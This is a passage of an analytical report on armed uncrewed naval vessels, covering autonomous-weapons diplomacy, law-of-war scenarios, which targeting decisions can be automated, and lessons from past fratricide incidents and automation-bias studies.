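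International talks have produced no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. Drafts circulated by the group's chair would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and require human judgement and control over other autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. It was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but even an agreed report would not be binding, and states would still have to negotiate and ratify a new instrument.

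About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and so spare civilians. It has instead promoted a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, with three against. The vote shows broad support for discussion but not for any particular rule. Existing law applies to an armed USV whatever happens in the talks.

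### An approved strike

Suppose two countries are at war and an enemy corvette lies at anchor. Analysts identify it from a satellite image and confirm this with video from a drone aircraft. The task force commander has authority to attack enemy warships there if her staff expect no civilian deaths. Her legal adviser points out a ferry berth 400 metres away, where the last sailing is at 01:00. The staff choose two explosive boats over a missile because an operator can turn the boats away until shortly before impact. She approves the attack at 01:30.

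The boats have 40 nautical miles to cover at 30 knots, so the approval will be 80 minutes old when they arrive. At 02:35, with the boats 7.5 miles out, the drone shows a civilian water barge with about four people aboard alongside the corvette. The approval assumed no civilians would be present, so the mission commander should not proceed on it. He holds the boats and asks for a new decision.

Four deaths might not be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying a corvette that can sink ships, so an attack could still be proportionate. But if the barge is likely to leave within half an hour and the corvette is not, waiting is a feasible precaution, and the law requires it. If a ferry with 200 passengers had arrived instead of the barge, the officer whose authority covers that level of harm would almost certainly have to cancel the attack.

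The directive adds little to this case. An operator selected one ship, so the boats are at most semi-autonomous and need no senior review. After the first boat hits, the mission commander still has to decide whether to let the second one attack. If the crew are abandoning ship and the corvette is plainly out of action, he should turn the second boat away.

### A fast attack boat approaches

In this peacetime case, an armed USV is loitering in an international strait when a boat with five people aboard heads for it at 40 knots from three nautical miles away. The watch officer has four and a half minutes before the boat reaches the USV. If she orders the USV to run in the opposite direction at 35 knots, the gap closes at only five knots and she has 36 minutes, which is enough time to warn the boat's crew by radio and call a destroyer. While the USV can still retreat safely, she would struggle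 to show that killing five people was necessary.

If a fast boat keeps approaching a USV and a man aboard uncovers a machine gun, that may well demonstrate hostile intent, and the US standing rules of engagement could then allow the USV's operator to fire. Her commander can restrict that permission in advance. For an ordinary surveillance boat he should do so, telling her to erase the boat's codes and accept its loss. If the USV carries missiles that the attacking crew could seize, he might keep the permission in place but require her to ask him first if the link allows.

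If the fast boat turns towards an American destroyer, the officer is helping to defend several hundred sailors and can fire sooner. Under the standing rules, she can defend a foreign tanker only if the president or the defence secretary has authorised US forces to defend foreign nationals and their property, so she needs to know before the patrol whether either has done so. In a declared war against the fast boat's navy, she could attack the boat once she had identified it and would have no duty to retreat.

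### An attack after contact is lost

In the wartime case, an explosive boat is approaching an enemy patrol ship that an operator has marked, and the link fails 12 minutes before impact. The boat's camera is still tracking the ship. If the approving officer foresaw the loss of contact and authorised the boat to finish the attack without it, the boat resembles a homing missile that nobody can recall, and the strike can be lawful. The officer should have given that permission only after judging that civilians were unlikely to come close in those 12 minutes. If the plan does not cover a lost link, the permission to attack should end when the link fails.

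Suppose the boat loses sight of the ship in rain, and ten minutes later its software detects a similar one four miles away. The boat must not attack it, because the operator selected a particular ship, and a semi-autonomous weapon that chose another of the same type would become an autonomous one. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete its engagement as intended has to stop or request input from an operator, so a boat with no link has to stop.

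The officer might instead have ordered the boat to attack any ship of that class within a set area, whether or not the boat stayed in contact. Three senior officials would first have had to approve the weapon for such use, unless the deputy secretary had waived the review. The order would also have needed a short time limit, because a ship making 15 knots can be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles after 20 minutes, and about 707 after an hour. A larger area is more likely to contain a vessel that nobody considered when approving the attack.

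When the time runs out, the boat should lock its weapon, record the time and start its lost-link plan. Even if the link returns a minute later and the enemy ship is in full view, the watch officer needs a new approval before the boat attacks.

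## Which decisions can be left to the boats?

The law and Pentagon policy let navies automate a good deal. An officer may approve an attack in advance and let software complete it, so navies also have to decide when that is wise. That depends on how predictably the software behaves in the waters where it will work, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much time there is, and whether a person knows something the boat cannot detect.

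### Steering, keeping formation and searching

Steering is the easiest job to hand over to the boats. Published rules cover most encounters between ships, engineers can test the software on thousands of simulated encounters, and an operator usually has minutes to correct a bad turn. People ashore may know something the boat doesn't, such as that a yacht race starts at noon, but they can account for it by setting a boundary the boat must not cross.

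Automated steering can still be dangerous if the people in charge do not understand it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The crew had shifted steering from one console to another without realising it. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. Ding traces such failures to the way the Pentagon buys software, in which contractors settle the design before sailors have tried it, so changes are expensive by the time sailors complain. USV operators should therefore try the steering controls while the contractor can still change them.

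Keeping formation takes constant small corrections, which software makes better than a distant operator with a delayed picture. The main danger is that a fault in one boat can endanger the boats near it. If two boats are travelling 100 metres apart at 30 knots and the leader stops dead, the one behind has about six seconds to avoid a collision, so an operator cannot intervene in time. A person should choose the formation and spacing, and the software should maintain them.

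Software can also search an area evenly for days, while a person would get bored. It typically errs by missing a vessel. A second search can correct this if the vessel is still there and someone suspects the mistake. The watch officer should set the search priorities, since she may know, for example, that smugglers changed their route last week. She can test the search by sending a friendly boat through the area unannounced to see whether the software detects it.

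### From a label to a shot

Classifying a contact means deciding what it is, such as a tanker, a trawler or a missile boat. Software can do this well for large ships in daylight. It is likely to do worse with small craft at night, disguised ships and types missing from its training images. A wrong label does no harm until someone acts on it, so software can label contacts without approval, as long as "unknown" is one of the labels. A person should confirm any label that could lead to the use of force.

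Choosing a target takes more than recognising an enemy ship. A commander may want to spare one warship because it is picking up survivors, or because sinking it could bring another country into the war. Radar cannot show either reason. Software can rank the possible targets, but a person should choose among them or narrowly define which ships the boats may attack.

A shot can't be undone, so an officer should first choose the particular ship to attack and check what is near it. Software can then reasonably pick the moment to launch and guide the weapon. The officer should be able to cancel the attack for as long as the link and the weapon allow.

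Defence against missiles is different because there is so little time. A small boat's radar can detect a missile skimming the waves from about 15 kilometres away, and at 300 metres a second the missile hits 50 seconds later. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at such missiles since about 1980. A slower attack drone, flying at 100 knots, takes three minutes to cover five nautical miles, which is enough time for a person to approve a shot at one drone but not at 20. Navies should set different rules for missiles and slow drones.

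When a USV is not guarding a crewed ship, only the USV is at risk, so its automatic defences can let a doubtful contact through.

| Job | How predictable is the software? | Can anyone undo an error? | Time to decide | What a person may know | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | High in open water, lower in harbours | Usually, until ships are close | Minutes | Other ships' plans | Software steers, operator can override |
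| Keeping formation | High | Usually | Seconds | Who needs to pass through | Software holds position, operator picks the formation |
| Searching | High for covering an area, lower for spotting small craft | Yes, if the target is still there | Hours | Fresh intelligence | Software searches, watch officer sets priorities |
| Classifying contacts | Good for large ships, poor for small or disguised ones | Yes, until someone acts | Minutes | Local habits, other sources | Software proposes, person confirms before any use of force |
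| Choosing targets | Low | Until the weapon hits, if someone can recall it | Minutes to hours | Political aims, surrenders | Person chooses |
| Firing at ships | High for aiming | No | Minutes | Whether the permission still fits | Person decides, software times and guides the shot |
| Stopping missiles | Good, but poor near friendly aircraft | No | Under a minute | Where friendly aircraft are | Software fires within strict limits, person can stop it |
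| Stopping slow drones | Moderate | No | A few minutes | Whose drones they are | Person approves, except in a massed attack |

### The case for delegating more

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS consider the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed craft. They want craft that can be given a goal, find the target and choose how to strike it. They also argue that operators won't be able to keep up with the data and the pace of decisions in a war with thousands of drones. The US military's new targeting doctrine makes a similar case about speed. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but according to NDTV it does not provide any.

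The need to react quickly is a good reason to automate missile defence but a weak one to automate attacks on ships. A corvette making 25 knots moves less than half a nautical mile in a minute, so an officer can usually spend several minutes on the decision.

Jamming is a better argument for letting the boat choose targets, since an enemy is almost certain to try it. An officer can already partly solve this by choosing the target before the link fails. Letting the boat look for new targets afterwards is riskier. An enemy who jams the link will probably also use decoys and false position signals, so the software would be choosing targets when it was most likely to be wrong.

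Operators are in short supply. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Their count suggests that navies could save most of the labour without delegating the decision to fire. Software that steers and watches the sensors would replace both the pilot and the sensor operator, while replacing the commander would save only one person.

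A massed attack can require decisions faster than anyone can consider them. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, accepts that an exception for local defence against such attacks "may be legitimate". The exception should apply only during the attack.

Bondar and Mande add that caution has a downside, because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. They want the United States to start experimenting in its own exercises. Navies can run such experiments without giving boats at sea any new permission to fire. Bondar and Mande also concede that nobody has yet fielded a craft that reliably does the whole job alone.

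### The case against

Abby Zeith, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) that the risk of mistaking civilians for military targets is high in crowded waters. Zeith puts the world's merchant fleet at about 112,500 vessels of at least 100 gross tons. Many fishing boats are too small to be included in that figure.

Even accurate software is dangerous when few of the vessels it watches are hostile. Suppose an uncrewed boat watches 1,000 vessels, of which five are enemy missile boats and the rest are civilian. Its software recognises 99 per cent of the missile boats and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of the civilian vessels as hostile. It will mark about five missile boats and ten civilian vessels, so about two-thirds of the vessels it marks as hostile will be civilian.

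The United States replies that automated targeting can be more accurate than people. That may be true for some targets, but a fair test would need a realistic mix of traffic, with far more fishing boats than warships.

Some scholars argue that the rules protecting civilians are looser at sea, partly because attacks there are less likely to harm them. If so, navies could delegate more decisions to the boats. Zeith rejects the argument and says that comments by several governments indicate that they reject it too. Her traffic figures also undermine the premise that attacks at sea are less likely to harm civilians, at least near ports and straits.

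*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a study by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, warns that uncrewed boats could contribute to escalation. Commanders may be more willing to act provocatively when no sailors are at risk. A malfunction could bring a boat too close to foreign forces, and senior officers may scrutinise its remote operators less closely. The study also gives the main counterargument, that officers may be more patient when only a machine is in danger.

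Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic are more concerned about accountability. In their 2023 review of the Pentagon's directive, they objected that it does not explain what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. There was little precedent, since in 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The two groups want "meaningful human control" instead, although "meaningful" isn't obviously more precise. Defenders of the policy can reply that a commander remains responsible for sending the weapon, but this is a good answer only if the commander had enough information and control to prevent the harm it caused.

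### People in the loop who still got it wrong

Keeping a person in the loop, the usual remedy for these dangers, does not always work. The crew of the USS Vincennes had accurate data when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard at 30 knots.

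One of the crew had queried the airliner's identification signal and received a military code, possibly from another aircraft near the runway. The equipment kept receiving signals from the area where he had first pointed it, unless he moved that setting by hand to follow the airliner. He announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

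About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another crewman began mistakenly reporting that the airliner was descending. Three others also believed this, though perhaps not independently. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this error alone was decisive and defended Rogers's decision. He also recommended redesigning the displays to support rapid decisions and looking at ways for the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

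The crews of American Patriot missile batteries had the opposite problem in the 2003 Iraq war, trusting the machine too much. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system needs a person's approval to fire, but in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it.

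According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks and trained crews to trust the software. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the batteries were likely to hit a friendly aircraft even if errors were very rare. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, and a battery could receive almost no information from other units.

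After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one of them fired. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, so its seeker found the F/A-18.

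An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. After the engagement, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile may arrive before that permission does, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. The Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. On an armed USV, an order to get ready should never be able to fire the weapon.

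Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier, and Houthi forces had attacked it with missiles and drones hours before, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they also blamed rushed training and failed equipment.

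### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. A person may act on bad advice, or do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that makes operators enthusiastic about the software without teaching them how it fails could therefore do harm.

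Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

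In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and her colleagues seem to have included cases in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They counted 516 trials with AI advice, close to the total of about 524 that should have resulted from 236 cadets, five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions.

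The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This is encouraging because it suggests that operators will use honest information about a boat's limits. But the experiment did not involve long watches or real danger, and it could not measure what people miss when no alert appears. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and an operator who sees the software's label first may well find it harder to disagree.

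Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a boat's software could therefore make its operators check less. To counter this, operators could sometimes have to enter their own judgement before the console shows the label, and instructors could plant wrong labels in training.

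Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. But Crowe wrote in 1988 that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew did get accurate altitude data wrong, but more likely because they already expected an F-14 than because of algorithm aversion.

### Twelve contacts in two minutes

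Suppose one operator supervises an armed USV that guards a convoy in wartime. Twelve fast boats come out from behind an island. The software labels eight as enemy attack craft and four as civilian, and recommends firing at the eight. In two minutes the boats will be close enough to attack the convoy. If the operator checks all the labels, she has ten seconds for each boat.

Finding a contact and opening its picture might take three seconds, and recording a decision another two. That leaves five seconds to look, less than participants in the aircraft experiment had to answer a much simpler question. She can confirm that the contact is in the permitted area and might notice an obvious passenger ferry. She has no time to compare the picture with a drone's view or ask a colleague, so her approval means little more than that she saw no reason to object.

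If the software labels each contact correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all twelve labels are right is only 54 per cent. That chance rises to 74 per cent if the hurried operator catches half the errors, and to 94 per cent if she has enough time to catch nine in ten. These rates are invented, but they show that her approval is useful only if she has time to find mistakes.

If the operator takes 20 seconds over each contact, she will examine only six of the twelve. If the USV needs her approval to fire, it will leave the other six alone, and some of them may attack the convoy. If it fires unless she objects, it may attack boats she never examined. Firing by default can be justified against missiles, which carry nobody, but not against small craft that may be fishing boats.

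The navy could give her more time in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two more operators | 30 seconds per contact, minus the time needed to divide them up | All three must already be following the situation |
| A drone that sees the boats four minutes sooner | 30 seconds per contact | Needs another aircraft and suitable weather |
| An area limit, so that she considers only boats that cross a line near the convoy | 24 seconds per contact if five cross | An enemy may fire from beyond the line |
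| A target limit, so that the USV fires automatically only at missiles | She can spend her time on boats with people aboard | The software must recognise missiles reliably |
| Advance permission that expires after 30 minutes | An officer makes most of the decision before the boats appear | The officer cannot foresee exactly who will be there |

Adding operators is the simplest solution, but they are scarce, and one robot commander at Fort Campbell found that sharing the job increased their own workload. An area limit is much less demanding. If five boats cross the line and a second operator helps, the operators have 48 seconds for each contact, enough for a second look from another camera. The convoy could also turn away to gain time. If there is still too little time to identify a boat, the USV should not fire at it unless the boat attacks.

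### Do limits set beforehand count as control?

Human Rights Watch argues that control includes both a mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. By that standard, an officer who sets a boat's limits and then cannot stop it has made the judgement but given up the means to act on it. For an attack that lasts minutes, a defender of advance limits could fairly answer that someone who launches an ordinary torpedo cannot stop it either, but the comparison does not hold for a boat that hunts for days.

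Limits give an officer control only if she can predict what the boat will meet within them. Suppose civilian vessels enter an area at random, on average once every half hour. The chance that at least one has entered since the officer last checked is 15 per cent after five minutes, 39 per cent after 15 minutes and 86 per cent after an hour. In a remote area where a vessel enters on average once every two days, the chance after an hour is 2 per cent. A one-hour permission therefore leaves the officer largely in control in the remote area but not in the busy one.

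Limits on target type work similarly. "Large warships transmitting a particular military radar signal" is a fairly predictable category, while "fast small craft" could include smugglers, fishermen and a harbour pilot. The officer also needs to know how often the software mistakes one type of vessel for another in the weather where the boats are operating.

An officer who spends an hour setting good limits may exercise more control than an operator who approves a contact every ten seconds. But limits on area, time and target type cannot cover everything that matters, such as whether a warship has surrendered. Limits alone are adequate only for short attacks on targets whose status is unlikely to change. In longer operations, someone should keep watching and be able to stop the boat.

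Officers should have to reassess the area before they renew an expired permission. If they can renew it with one click, many will do so from habit, and the renewal will be no more of a check than a ten-second approval.

### Signals and warnings from an empty boat

A government that sends a warship to a disputed coast shows that it is willing to risk its sailors there. Sending a USV is a weaker signal, because the government risks only money and equipment. Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, argues that operators and adversaries perceive crewed and uncrewed vessels differently, and that this affects diplomacy, political signalling and escalation.

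An article in War on the Rocks proposes using uncrewed vessels for some freedom-of-navigation operations, in which a navy sails through waters to challenge another country's excessive claim to them. It argues that if someone miscalculates, the collision will damage equipment but kill nobody. That is true only if both vessels are uncrewed, and the other country may well send a crewed coastguard cutter.

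A rival may also feel freer to seize or ram an uncrewed boat. Baker (2025) argues in *Caught in the Undertow* that unclear maritime law makes the response to such acts harder to predict, so one side may provoke a stronger reaction than it expected. According to CNA, the absence of casualties reduces the pressure to retaliate but may also make the original attack more tempting. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by saying in advance how they will treat interference with their boats.

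Routine steering needs no approval, but a watch officer should approve any close approach to a foreign warship. If software steers a boat within 200 metres of a frigate to read its hull number, the frigate's crew may mistake the boat for an explosive one beginning its attack.

Warnings matter more when a boat has nobody aboard. Zeith notes that under the traditional rules for stopping merchant ships, a warship had to increase force in stages, including warning shots. An uncrewed boat can go through more stages than a crewed ship because waiting endangers only the boat. Software can safely use lights, sirens and recorded radio messages in several languages. A person should approve any warning shot, since the people on the other vessel may take it for an attack that missed and fire back. Someone also has to listen for a reply, because a skipper whose engine has failed cannot obey an order to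 turn away and needs to be able to explain why. If the link is down and nobody can hear him, the boat should back off instead of moving to the next stage.
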